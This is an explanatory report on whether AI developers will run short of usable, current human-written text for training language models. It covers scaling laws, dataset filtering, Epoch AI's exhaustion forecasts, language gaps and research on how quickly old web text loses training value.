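# Data exhaustion: whether stale and scarce internet data will limit AI training

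## What training data is and what it means to run out

Data exhaustion is the prospect that developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will run short of human-written text, the main material for training them. Most of that text comes from the public web, where developers have gathered trillions of words, though little of the web is suitable for training. Researchers disagree about whether the supply can run out in any sense that matters, partly because "running out" can mean several different things.

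### Tokens, pretraining and loss

Software splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. A token may be a short word, a piece of a longer one or a punctuation mark. A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so a trillion tokens is about 750 billion words.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then changes the model's parameters (the billions of adjustable numbers inside it) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens teaches the model a great deal, because most tasks that people can put into words can be written as text to continue. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an English sentence followed by "translated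 to French is", where the correct continuation is a translation.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. A token given a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, and one predicted with certainty has a loss of zero. The model's loss is the average over a large body of unseen text, and is sometimes called log-perplexity. Lower is better, but the loss cannot reach zero because a writer could nearly always have continued differently.

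An epoch is one full pass of training over a dataset. A model trained for four epochs on one trillion tokens processes each text four times, for a total of four trillion tokens. Reports on new models do not always make clear whether they give the size of the dataset or the total number of tokens processed in training.

### From the crawl to the training set

Most public training sets start from Common Crawl, an archive of web snapshots that goes back to 2007 and holds over 250 billion pages. A raw page is code, with menus and cookie notices around the main text, so developers first have to extract that text. How they extract it affects how well the model performs. Penedo and colleagues, at the AI company Hugging Face, trained small models that differed only in their data, and the models trained on carefully extracted text clearly outperformed those trained on Common Crawl's own text files.

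Developers next filter the pages with simple rules that remove spam and adult sites, pages that are too short, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases and, for an English-language model, pages in other languages. They then remove duplicates, which are common in web data because crawlers revisit the same sites, mirrors and aggregators republish other people's pages, and headers and footers recur across a site. To find near-copies, developers commonly use MinHash, which reduces each document to a set of numerical fingerprints of its short word sequences. When the fingerprints of several documents agree closely enough, the developer keeps one document and drops the rest.

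*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, records how much data is removed at each step.

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| 104 Common Crawl snapshots, to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
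| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The 9.7 billion documents hold about 8 trillion tokens. The Olmo team scored each document for quality with a classifier, a small program trained to distinguish question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations from ordinary web text. The team then drew 4.5 trillion tokens of web text, repeating some of the better documents, for a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. About one crawled document in eighty ended up in the mix. Many of the others were copies, so discarding them wasted little.

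These figures depend heavily on the developer's choices, not just on what is on the web. Penedo and colleagues had 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots after basic filtering. Removing near-copies across all the snapshots at once left 4 trillion, while removing them within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion. The smaller set was not cleaner. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth that survived removal across all snapshots contained more advertising and more lists of keywords than the nine tenths removed, and it produced a worse model. A plausible reason is that good pages are copied more often; *Olmo 3* treats a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality. Penedo and colleagues kept the larger set, filtered it further and published 15 trillion tokens. Two careful teams working from much the same archive therefore ended up with pools of 8 and 15 trillion tokens.

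### The scaling law and its floor

How much a given amount of text is worth follows, roughly, from an empirical regularity known as a scaling law. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss L with a formula in the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

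L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would incur, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^b is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the fit. More parameters and more text each lower the loss, with diminishing returns, but each reduces only its own penalty.

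The constants in the original paper were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the error to a fitting program that had stopped too early and to an exponent that the paper had rounded too coarsely. From 240 data points, which they recovered from one of the paper's figures, they obtained:

L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the size penalty is 0.081, the data penalty is 0.075 and the loss is 1.974. If the model is made ten times larger and trained on the same text, the loss falls to 1.929. At a hundred times the size it is 1.909, and at a thousand times it is 1.900. The data penalty stays at 0.075, so 1.892 is the floor for a model of any size trained on this text. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the loss would be 1.886, which is lower than an infinitely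 large model could reach on the original 1.4 trillion tokens. The floor falls slowly as text is added, since halving the data penalty takes nearly seven times as much text.

The third decimals are not very reliable this far beyond the models in the fit, but the existence of a floor follows from the form of the equation, whatever their values. The equation describes one way of training on one kind of text, and a better method or better text would change the constants. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) presents evidence that constants fitted in the usual way overstate the benefit of additional text in extremely data-heavy runs. Every model in the runs behind the law saw less than one epoch, so D counted only fresh tokens, and the law does not measure the benefit of training on the same text again.

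### Twenty tokens per parameter, and far beyond

A developer with a fixed computing budget has to divide it between model size and training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a model twice the size can train on only half the text. The loss is lowest where one percent more parameters and one percent more text would reduce it equally, which is where aA/N^a equals bB/D^b. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation and notes that a and b are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant as budgets grow. The ratio is about 20. In the example above, both sides of the equation are about 0.028, so that model is almost exactly at the optimum.

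Hoffmann and colleagues built this model, named it Chinchilla, and tested it against Gopher, an earlier model that was trained with the same amount of computation but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla, with a quarter as many parameters, scored 67.6 percent on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60.0 percent.

This compute-optimal rule, from 2022, is a large part of why people worry about running out of text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra computation to make models larger. Under their advice, a hundredfold increase in computation required roughly three times as much text, while the new rule requires ten times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a model with one trillion parameters would need 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion would need 216 trillion.

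Developers have since moved to overtraining, which means training a model on more text than is compute-optimal for its size. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, observe that developers rarely train the models they deploy at the 2022 ratio, because answering users also takes computation, and a larger model needs more for each answer. A company that expects heavy use therefore does better with a smaller model and a longer training run. In the experiments in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter.

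The research institute Epoch AI has an *Open-weight models* page that tracks models anyone can download. In August 2025, it found that the ratio of training tokens to parameters in these models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The examples below draw on Hoffmann and colleagues, Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* data, and two reports from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

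| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 3-70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion (49 billion active) | 33 trillion | 21 (673 per active parameter) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 billion (16 billion active) | 45 trillion | 82 (2,810 per active parameter) |

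The DeepSeek models use only a fraction of their parameters, called active parameters, for any given token. How far they exceed the rule depends on whether one counts active or total parameters, and by total parameters DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly exceeds it at all. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models that use every parameter for every token, so it does not settle which count to use. Whichever count one uses, the token totals in the table rose from 1.4 trillion to 45 trillion in four years.

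### Four ways of running out

Developers are some way from running out of data in the literal sense of having used all public text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens of text and that all the pages in Google's index contain 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 to 2,100 trillion. It estimates 3,100 trillion for the whole internet, including pages that search engines do not index. These totals are for raw text, while DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens, about an eighth of them from material that combines images and text, are what remained after cleaning.

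A developer may instead run out of good text while plenty of bad text remains. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that quality has no accepted measure, so they count one dataset as better than another of similar size if it trains a better model. Based on earlier filtering experiments, they estimate that 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text is usable without much loss of performance. A stricter standard leaves far less. When Penedo and colleagues kept only the pages that a classifier had rated highly educational, their 15 trillion tokens shrank to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on this smaller set did much better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but at 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough for a model of only 65 billion parameters.

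Text can also be plentiful and well written but out of date. Its loss of value with age is called staleness. More old code, for example, won't help a programmer who has a question about a library released last month. Olmo 3, a late-2025 model, was trained on web pages from no later than December 2024 and a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. DeepSeek's developers added code from newly released software projects to V4.1-Flash's training set to reflect how programmers work now.

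Developers can also run short of data because they cannot access text that is good and current. Nicola Jones, writing in *Nature* in December 2024, reported an audit of the best and most heavily used web sources in three common training sets. Site owners had restricted crawlers' access to less than 3 percent of the tokens in those sources in 2023, and to between 20 and 33 percent a year later. Villalobos told Jones that private messages and other proprietary material probably contain another quadrillion tokens, many of them low-quality or duplicated, enough to postpone a shortage by about a year and a half.

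These shortages can occur separately. If spam doubled the size of the web, there would be more text in total but no more good text. If every newspaper opened its archive, developers would gain a lot of good text, nearly all of it old.

### Stock and flow

The stock is all the usable text at a given time, and the flow is the new text that people add each year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, or 6 to 16 percent of their estimate for the whole internet. They assume that the indexed web grows by between 0 and 10 percent a year, partly because old pages disappear. Estimates of the share of links that go dead each year range from 2 to 16 percent. At 10 percent annual growth, the stock would take about seven years to double, whereas training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, which means doubling in under ten months. If these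 trends continue, demand must eventually catch up with the stock, which Villalobos and colleagues expected to happen between 2026 and 2032. After that, a developer who wants more human text has to wait for people to add it.

Staleness and access restrictions mainly affect the flow of new text. When a site blocks crawlers, developers keep the copies they made earlier but lose whatever the site publishes afterwards, which is the only text that could bring those copies up to date.

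The data exhaustion argument combines three claims. The first is that demand for public human text is outgrowing a finite supply. The second is that the text developers already hold loses value as the world and its language change. The third is that AI weakens people's reasons to write and publish anything new, because it answers questions that once sent readers to websites and forums. If all three are true, models, their users and the people who create the text could all end up worse off. The opposing view is that data need not limit progress, because developers can reuse text, train on synthetic data (text that a model has written or rewritten), find new human sources, and improve models in ways that do not require more text.

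## The case that public human text is running out

The argument that public human text is running out rests largely on Epoch AI's 2024 forecast. The institute estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text, and gave an 80 percent chance that a single training run would need all of it between 2026 and 2032. The supply estimate is rough, but demand grows so fast that even a large error would move the date by only a year or two.

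### Estimating the supply

Nobody has a complete list of web pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index from word counts. They measured how often words occur in a large collection of cleaned web pages, picked 100 words ranging from common to rare, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in the collection and Google reports 300 million results, the index should hold about 300 billion pages. Estimates from single words are noisy, so they took the median of all 100, which was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl covers about 75 billion distinct addresses (its larger page count includes repeat visits).

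Google's result counts are an unreliable basis for the estimate. The team used Google's programming interface, which returned about twice as many results as the ordinary search page. The mix of languages may also skew the total, because English makes up about 45 percent of Common Crawl but, by one estimate, only 20 percent of the web. Correcting for that would multiply the total by 2.25 at most. The index has also fluctuated for a decade without clearly growing, which may mean that old pages vanish as fast as new ones appear, or that Google limits the index's size. If Google does limit it, the web holds more text than this method can detect.

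The median estimate for the index is 510 trillion tokens of raw text, or about 2,000 tokens a page. To get what it calls the effective stock, Epoch AI keeps only the usable 10 to 40 percent, then multiplies by an estimated factor of two to five to account for training on the same text more than once. Taking a middle value from each range gives 510 × 0.2 × 3.2, or about 325 trillion tokens, close to the published figure of 300 trillion. With these middle values, only about 100 trillion of the tokens are distinct text.

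The published 90 percent interval runs from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. Multiplying the lowest values of the three estimates would give 26 trillion, and multiplying the highest would give 4,200 trillion, but all three are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

### Projecting the demand

Villalobos and colleagues projected demand in two ways and gave each equal weight. One projection extends the past growth of training sets, which was 2.4-fold a year. The largest training sets of known size in early 2024 were those of Databricks' DBRX, with 12 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3, with 15 trillion.

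The other projection starts from computation. Putting the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter (N = D/20) into the formula for training operations, C = 6ND, gives

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

and therefore D = √(C/0.3). The formula gives a rough figure for models whose developers keep their dataset sizes secret. Outside estimates put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 operations each, which implies some 13 trillion tokens if the developers followed the compute-optimal rule.

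The team took future values of C from an earlier projection, which is based on the growth of the largest training runs from 2010 to 2022 and allows spending of up to 1 percent of world output. The projection follows the historical trend until about 2030 and then flattens, as chips, electricity and money become harder to find.

The median estimate is that demand reaches supply in 2028, with a training run of about 5 × 10^28 operations. Dividing that number by 0.3 and taking the square root gives 408 trillion tokens, for a model with about 20 trillion parameters. This is somewhat more than the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens but well within the interval for that estimate, and the team also expected the stock to grow a little before 2028.

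Because demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a threefold error in the estimate of supply moves the date when demand exceeds supply by about 15 months. If only 100 trillion tokens are usable, demand exceeds supply in 2027 instead of 2028. If 1,000 trillion are usable, that happens in 2029 or 2030. Errors in the growth rate of demand matter more because they compound.

### How overtraining moves the date

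These dates assume compute-optimal training, but developers usually train on more text. If a developer uses k times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, the formula becomes D = √(kC/0.3). Fivefold overtraining needs 2.2 times as much text for the same computation, and hundredfold overtraining needs ten times as much.

| Tokens per parameter | Text needed for a run of 10^26 operations | Operations at which a run needs 300 trillion tokens | Year in Epoch AI's projection |
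|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 18 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^28 | 2028 |
| 100 (5 times) | 41 trillion tokens | 5.4 × 10^27 | 2027 |
| 2,000 (100 times) | 183 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10^26 | 2025 |

How much sooner overtraining exhausts the text depends on how fast computation grows. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. With fivefold overtraining, a run uses up the same text with one fifth of the computation, which developers reach a year sooner. Hundredfold overtraining brings the exhaustion date forward by nearly three years.

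To see how much overtraining would pay, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a company that sells its model's output by the token. If the company sells I tokens at price P, and each takes 2N operations to produce, its profit is

I(P − 2N) − 6ND

with prices and computing costs in the same units. Sales rise as the model improves and fall as the price rises, and training and serving users have to fit within one computing budget. Overtraining a smaller model lets the company charge less. When customers care only a little about price, the most profitable ratio is close to 20 tokens per parameter. When they care more, it is about five times that, and when they respond strongly to both price and quality, it can reach a hundred times.

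The team considered fivefold overtraining a reasonable assumption for the largest models. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about 11 times the compute-optimal ratio and the 8-billion-parameter version at close to 100 times. Developers have tended to overtrain their largest models least, because extra training costs the most for those models. If one accepts the rest of the forecast, 2027 is therefore a better central date than 2028.

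### The forecast that failed, and its replacement

In an earlier forecast from the same institute, *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, with median dates in 2024. Those dates have passed, but the paper projected that low-quality text would last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

In that version, high-quality text meant text that had already passed some test of usefulness, such as approval by editors, review by other scientists or votes from readers. The authors looked at what earlier training sets contained and estimated how far developers could expand each part, such as books, scientific papers and public code. Their estimate was about 9 trillion words in total, while the largest training set at the time held 2 trillion.

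The training of Llama 3 refuted this in 2024, because it used 15 trillion tokens, more than the entire estimated stock of good text. Epoch AI gave two reasons for revising the estimate. First, experiments in 2023 showed that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than curated collections of books and papers. Because the web is far larger than those collections, the estimate of good text rose fivefold. Second, other experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the effective stock another two to five times. Together, these changes account for most of the increase from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion.

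The failure is a good reason to distrust any single date. The amount of usable text depends on what developers know how to use, and advances in that knowledge raised the estimate about thirtyfold in less than two years. A critic could reasonably expect the estimate to rise again.

But the thirtyfold increase postponed the median date by only about four years, from 2024 to 2028, about the time demand takes to grow thirtyfold at 2.4-fold a year. Gaining another four years in the same way would take 9,000 trillion tokens, and the estimate for the whole internet is only 3,100 trillion. Better filtering cannot yield more text than exists, so another four-year delay would have to come from repeating text much more during training or from using something other than public human text.

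Some of the obvious ways to supplement public text look small compared with this demand. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, most of them closed to outsiders, and Twitter about 17 trillion. Using a rough conversion of 30 tokens for each image or second of video, they estimated that ten years of the world's photographs are equivalent to a few hundred trillion tokens of text, and all online video to about a quadrillion. Either would delay the shortage by a year or two. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages and produce 70 trillion words in a year. That is about as much text as Common Crawl holds, and demand is forecast to pass that level before 2028.

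### "Peak data"

Soon afterwards, two prominent figures in the industry said that developers had already reached the limit. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". He compared training data to a fossil fuel and argued that pretraining in its current form would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. In January 2025, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, said in an online interview that developers had in effect used up the sum of human knowledge for training during 2024.

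These statements carry some weight because both men knew things about large training runs that outsiders don't. But neither gave figures, and it is hard to tell what they thought had run out. Musk's claim cannot be right if he meant that every usable public text was already in a training set. Epoch AI's estimate of the stock of such text in 2024 was about twenty times the size of Llama 3's training set, and several developers have since disclosed sets much larger than Llama 3's. His claim is easier to defend if it refers only to the best text, such as books, encyclopedias and scientific papers, which is much scarcer and which developers collected first. Sutskever's claim was about growth, so it could be true even if plenty of text remained unused. Both expected development to continue by other means and mentioned synthetic data.

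### Dataset sizes since 2024

The forecast can now be checked against later models. Starting from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024, growth of 2.4-fold a year gives 36 trillion in April 2025 and 86 trillion in April 2026. The 2025 projection was close to what companies reported that month, which was about 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and about 40 trillion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The largest figure from DeepSeek in 2026 is 45 trillion, about half the projection for that year.

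No developer has disclosed a training run anywhere near 300 trillion tokens, so the 2025 date projected under hundredfold overtraining has passed without the predicted result. That date required developers to overtrain their very largest models that much, but the high ratios can also occur in smaller models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, used 2,810 tokens per active parameter, about 140 times the compute-optimal ratio. Because it has only 16 billion active parameters, its training took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a small fraction of the compute used in the largest runs.

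The slower growth among models with disclosed training set sizes is weak evidence about frontier models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish theirs and their largest runs use far more computation than DeepSeek's. The disclosed totals can also include synthetic text, images and repeated passes over the same data, so 45 trillion tokens may contain much less distinct human writing.

Slower growth in token totals could mean either that developers are finding it harder to get good text, as the exhaustion argument predicts, or that they have found better uses for their computing power. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of possible routes to superhuman AI, notes that later stages of training, often built on synthetic tasks and selected data, have begun to match or overtake pretraining as the largest use of computation. This shift weakens the link between computation and text that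 half of the demand projection depends on. If only half of a model's training computation goes to pretraining, the compute-optimal amount of text falls by about 30 percent.

The slowdown also does little to remove the eventual limit. If demand grew 2.4-fold a year from 45 trillion tokens, it would reach 300 trillion in a little over two years. At the slower pace since 2024, roughly a tripling every two years, it would take about three and a half years. Either way, demand would reach the limit around 2029 or 2030, within the original interval.

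The 2024 forecast is still the one usually cited. *From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, cites it when saying that high-quality text will run out later this decade, and treats this as an obstacle that developers may or may not overcome. Press reports in 2026 said that Epoch AI expects exhaustion "within six years", which matches 2032, the end of the 2024 forecast's interval.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that the computation used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without reaching hard limits in energy, chips or data. It adds that continued growth of fivefold a year would mean an increase of about 3,000-fold. The compute-to-tokens formula gives a compute-optimal training set of about 200 trillion tokens for a 125-fold increase from 10^26 operations, a starting point the largest runs have probably passed. That is within Epoch AI's central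 estimate, but fivefold overtraining would raise the requirement to 460 trillion, which exceeds it. A 3,000-fold increase would require 1,000 trillion tokens even without overtraining, which is the top of the estimated range. Data would therefore start to limit training somewhere between the two growth paths. The report's experts disagreed on whether a scarcity of good data would force developers to change their methods.

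### Languages with little text

The supply of public text varies widely between languages, which a world total doesn't show. English has by far the most text online, and text in many other languages is already scarce. Chinese text is scarce even though the language has over a billion speakers and China has some of the world's leading AI developers.

Estimates of how much of the web is in Chinese vary widely. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, cites a figure of 1.3 percent from the tracking service W3Techs, compared with nearly half for English, 6 percent for Spanish and 5 percent for Japanese. *AI* (2024), by Sinolytics, a consultancy that specialises in China, puts Chinese at 5.2 percent of Common Crawl and English at 43.2 percent. Part of the difference is probably because W3Techs counts websites, so a forum with millions of pages counts the same as a small company's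 home page. The Common Crawl figure is more useful for this report because the share of text matters more for training.

If Chinese makes up the same share of usable text as it does of the web, between 4 and 16 trillion of Epoch AI's 300 trillion tokens are in Chinese. A compute-optimal training run of 10^26 operations needs 18 trillion tokens, so Chinese web text alone would already be too little for a run of that size, even at the higher estimate.

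No leading developer works that way. DeepSeek's 45 trillion tokens are nearly three times the higher estimate for Chinese, so most of them must come from other languages, code and other sources. Much of what a model learns from English text, such as arithmetic or chemistry, is also useful in Chinese. The shortage matters more for subjects that people write about mainly in Chinese, including local law, history and everyday life. Evidence from other languages suggests that such gaps can be large. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a test in which models correctly answered 79 percent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 percent of those about Ethiopia. It also cites an evaluation across 83 languages that found much weaker results in those with few digital resources. Chinese has far more digital resources than most of those languages, so its gap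 should be smaller.

Much Chinese writing is also on platforms whose data outside developers cannot use. Stan reports that the messaging service WeChat and the video service Douyin do not share their data with other companies. The share of Chinese on the open web therefore understates how much is written in Chinese. It also means the firms that own the big platforms have an advantage over other companies.

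The Chinese government is addressing the shortage through national planning. On June 8, 2026, its National Data Administration published a draft plan for high-quality training data. *The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the agency wants a wide range of validated datasets by 2028. These would include text, code, images, audio and video, and would cover established sectors such as manufacturing, farming, finance and healthcare, as well as newer ones such as self-driving vehicles and robots.

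The state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported in *China builds around 120,000 high-quality datasets* that the datasets totalled over 1,565 petabytes at the end of June, up more than 60 percent in three months. If all of this were text, at about four bytes a token, it would come to nearly 400,000 trillion tokens, over a hundred times the estimate for the whole internet. Nearly all of it must therefore be something other than written text, such as video, scans and machine readings. Such data may be very useful for factories and robots, but it does little to relieve a shortage of Chinese prose.

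Some observers still see the effort as a strength. Chen (2026), in *Why data may become China's most durable advantage in the AI race*, reports the view that China can win more easily on Chinese-language data than on advanced chips, where American export restrictions hold it back. Even if the state expands the supply of Chinese text, most of the world's languages have no government or industry able to spend on this scale.

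### After the stock is used

The forecast gives the point at which one training run would need as much text as the whole effective stock. It is not a prediction that progress will stop in 2028 or any other year. Developers who reach the limit can still scale up their models, but not efficiently, which is why co-author Tamay Besiroglu called data "a serious bottleneck" in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024).

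One way to keep improving models with a fixed stock of text is to make them larger, which researchers call undertraining. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could match the gains from up to a hundredfold increase in computation with unlimited text, but would require a hundred to a thousand times as much computation. Progress would continue for another three to six years, slowing until it levelled off. In the scaling law with the corrected constants, a compute-optimal model trained on 300 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.840, and making the model larger could not bring that below 1.827. That difference of 0.013 is more than half the gap between the compute-optimal model and an ideal predictor, which would have a loss of 1.817.

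Epoch AI concluded that progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, and expected developers to find them. It thought the most promising were synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data, and techniques that extract more from each token. It was optimistic partly because leading laboratories were spending far more on computation than on data, so a shortage would give them a strong reason to shift money towards data. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at the institute had projected that high-quality text would run out within about two years, but gave only about a 20 percent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040.

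## The case that old internet data loses its value

The argument is that a forum post from 2009 is worth less for training than one from last week, because it resembles less of what users now ask about. The stock of text can therefore lose value even while it grows, and a token count misses this because it weights old and new text equally. In the most direct measurement, Reddit text took seven to eight years to lose half its value for predicting new Reddit text. The rate varies greatly by subject, and some of what models learn from text hardly ages.

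### Measuring how fast text ages

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measure the value a dataset loses with age as an equivalent loss of size. They train a model on text from one period and measure its loss on text from a later period. They then calculate how much text from the later period would train the same kind of model to the same loss, and call that amount the equivalent size of the old dataset. If a model trained on 100 megabytes of posts from 2012 predicts posts from 2016 as well as one trained on 60 megabytes from 2016, the old text has kept 60 percent of its value.

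They used Reddit posts and comments from 2006 to 2018, leaving out those that readers had scored below two. They sorted the text into periods of at least 100 million words, which from 2012 onwards meant single months. For each period, they trained a small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with 44.9 million parameters, on samples that doubled in size from 1.25 million to 40 million words. The results gave them a curve of loss against the amount of training text, which converts any loss into an equivalent amount of text.

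After seven to eight years, 100 megabytes of text was worth about 50 megabytes of current text. The curves for different starting years were nearly the same, so the rate of decline seems to have been fairly steady. The estimates are noisier for recent text, where small errors in the loss produce large errors in the equivalent size, and some of these estimates came out above 100 percent.

A companion paper by Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, applies the same method to separate Reddit forums. An exponential decline fitted the measurements better than the alternative they tried.

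| Reddit text | Rate of decline per year | Half-life in years |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.004 | 169 |
| Relationships | 0.010 | 67 |
| Technology | 0.054 | 12.8 |
| All of Reddit | 0.084 | 8.2 |
| Politics | 0.151 | 4.6 |
| World news | 0.233 | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 0.245 | 2.8 |

The forum data covered only 2012 to 2018, so the figure for history means that the decline was almost too slow to detect. The smooth curves also hide sudden changes. Political text from October 2012 lost most of its value during 2015 and reached its lowest point in February 2016, as the American presidential campaign changed what people discussed.

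The paper suggests that text ages faster when new events are more frequent. NBA teams play 82 games a season, and text about the league has a half-life of 3.7 years. American football teams played 16 games a season, and the half-life is 6.9 years. Baseball fits less well, with 162 games and a half-life of 5.7 years, which the paper attributes to players' longer careers.

It's uncertain how far any of these rates apply to current models. A hundred megabytes is about 25 million tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, or 1.8 million times as many. The measurements also come from predicting Reddit conversations, which is a narrow test of how valuable text is.

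### Why more old text does not make up for its age

Valavi and colleagues also prove that, if language has changed, even an unlimited amount of old text is worth only a limited amount of new text. Suppose a model learns the language of 2012 perfectly. Its loss on today's text is then

H(P_now) + KL(P_now || P_2012)

H is the unpredictability of today's text, which no model can remove. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from predicting today's text with the probabilities of 2012 text. It is above zero whenever the two sets of probabilities differ, and more text from 2012 does not reduce it. A model trained on enough current text will do better than one trained only on text from 2012.

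Suppose, purely for illustration, that being out of date adds 0.03 to the loss in the scaling law from earlier in this report. With the corrected constants, 1.4 trillion old tokens are then worth about 0.56 trillion fresh ones, or 40 percent. Fifteen trillion old tokens are worth 2.4 trillion fresh ones, or 16 percent, and an infinite supply is worth 17 trillion. The percentage falls because additional text reduces the data penalty but not the 0.03. The paper therefore warns against discounting data by a fixed percentage a year, because the right discount depends on the size of the dataset as well as its age.

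The proof assumes that the model learns one set of probabilities from its training text and applies it to the present. A large model trained on text from many years can do better, because a page usually contains clues to when it was written. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, trained a model on text labelled with its date. The model memorised facts from the training period better and took less computation to update. But even with date labels, a model can't learn facts or words from text written before they existed.

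The same theory implies that adding old data can make a model worse. Mixing old text with new shifts the model's probabilities away from those of current text. Removing the oldest text makes the dataset smaller but more relevant, and the model improves if the gain in relevance is large enough. Valavi and colleagues conclude only that this may happen, and their Reddit experiment did not test it because it trained each model on a single period. They add that deletion is seldom the best response, because a developer can give old text less weight instead. Deletion is equivalent to a weight of zero, so the best choice of weights can never do worse than deletion.

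### The first experiments on ageing models

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) trained a model with 287 million parameters on articles published up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They compared it with a model trained on the same amount of text, some of it from the test period. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.

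The outdated model's perplexity was 6 percent higher on one collection of news, 16 percent higher on another and 8 percent higher on scientific abstracts. The gap widened as the test articles became more recent. The model's predictions worsened fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle topics. Its perplexity was 110 on words that had recently become common, such as "Novichok", compared with 22 on all words.

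A model 60 percent larger had lower perplexity overall, but its performance deteriorated just as quickly. By the end of 2019, the smaller model with recent training data outperformed the larger one without it. Both models were tiny by current standards, so this is weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase in size would do. The result does fit the theory, since extra parameters cannot supply information about events missing from the training data.

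Social media seems to age even faster. Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, trained a model on tweets up to early 2020 and found that it did 13.68 percent worse on tweets from the end of 2021 than on tweets from the last quarter its training data covered. The period in between was unusually eventful because of the coronavirus pandemic. On the same late-2021 tweets, the old model also scored 15 percent worse than a model the team had updated every three months, which suggests that its decline wasn't just due to later tweets being harder to predict. Part of the difference between the two models may come from the amount of data, because the updated model had seen about 30 percent more tweets.

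Newer text is not always better, however. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained models on web crawls from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them all on news from 2011. The later the crawl, the worse the model did. Text loses value the further it is in time from the period of interest, so age matters to developers because their users live in the present.

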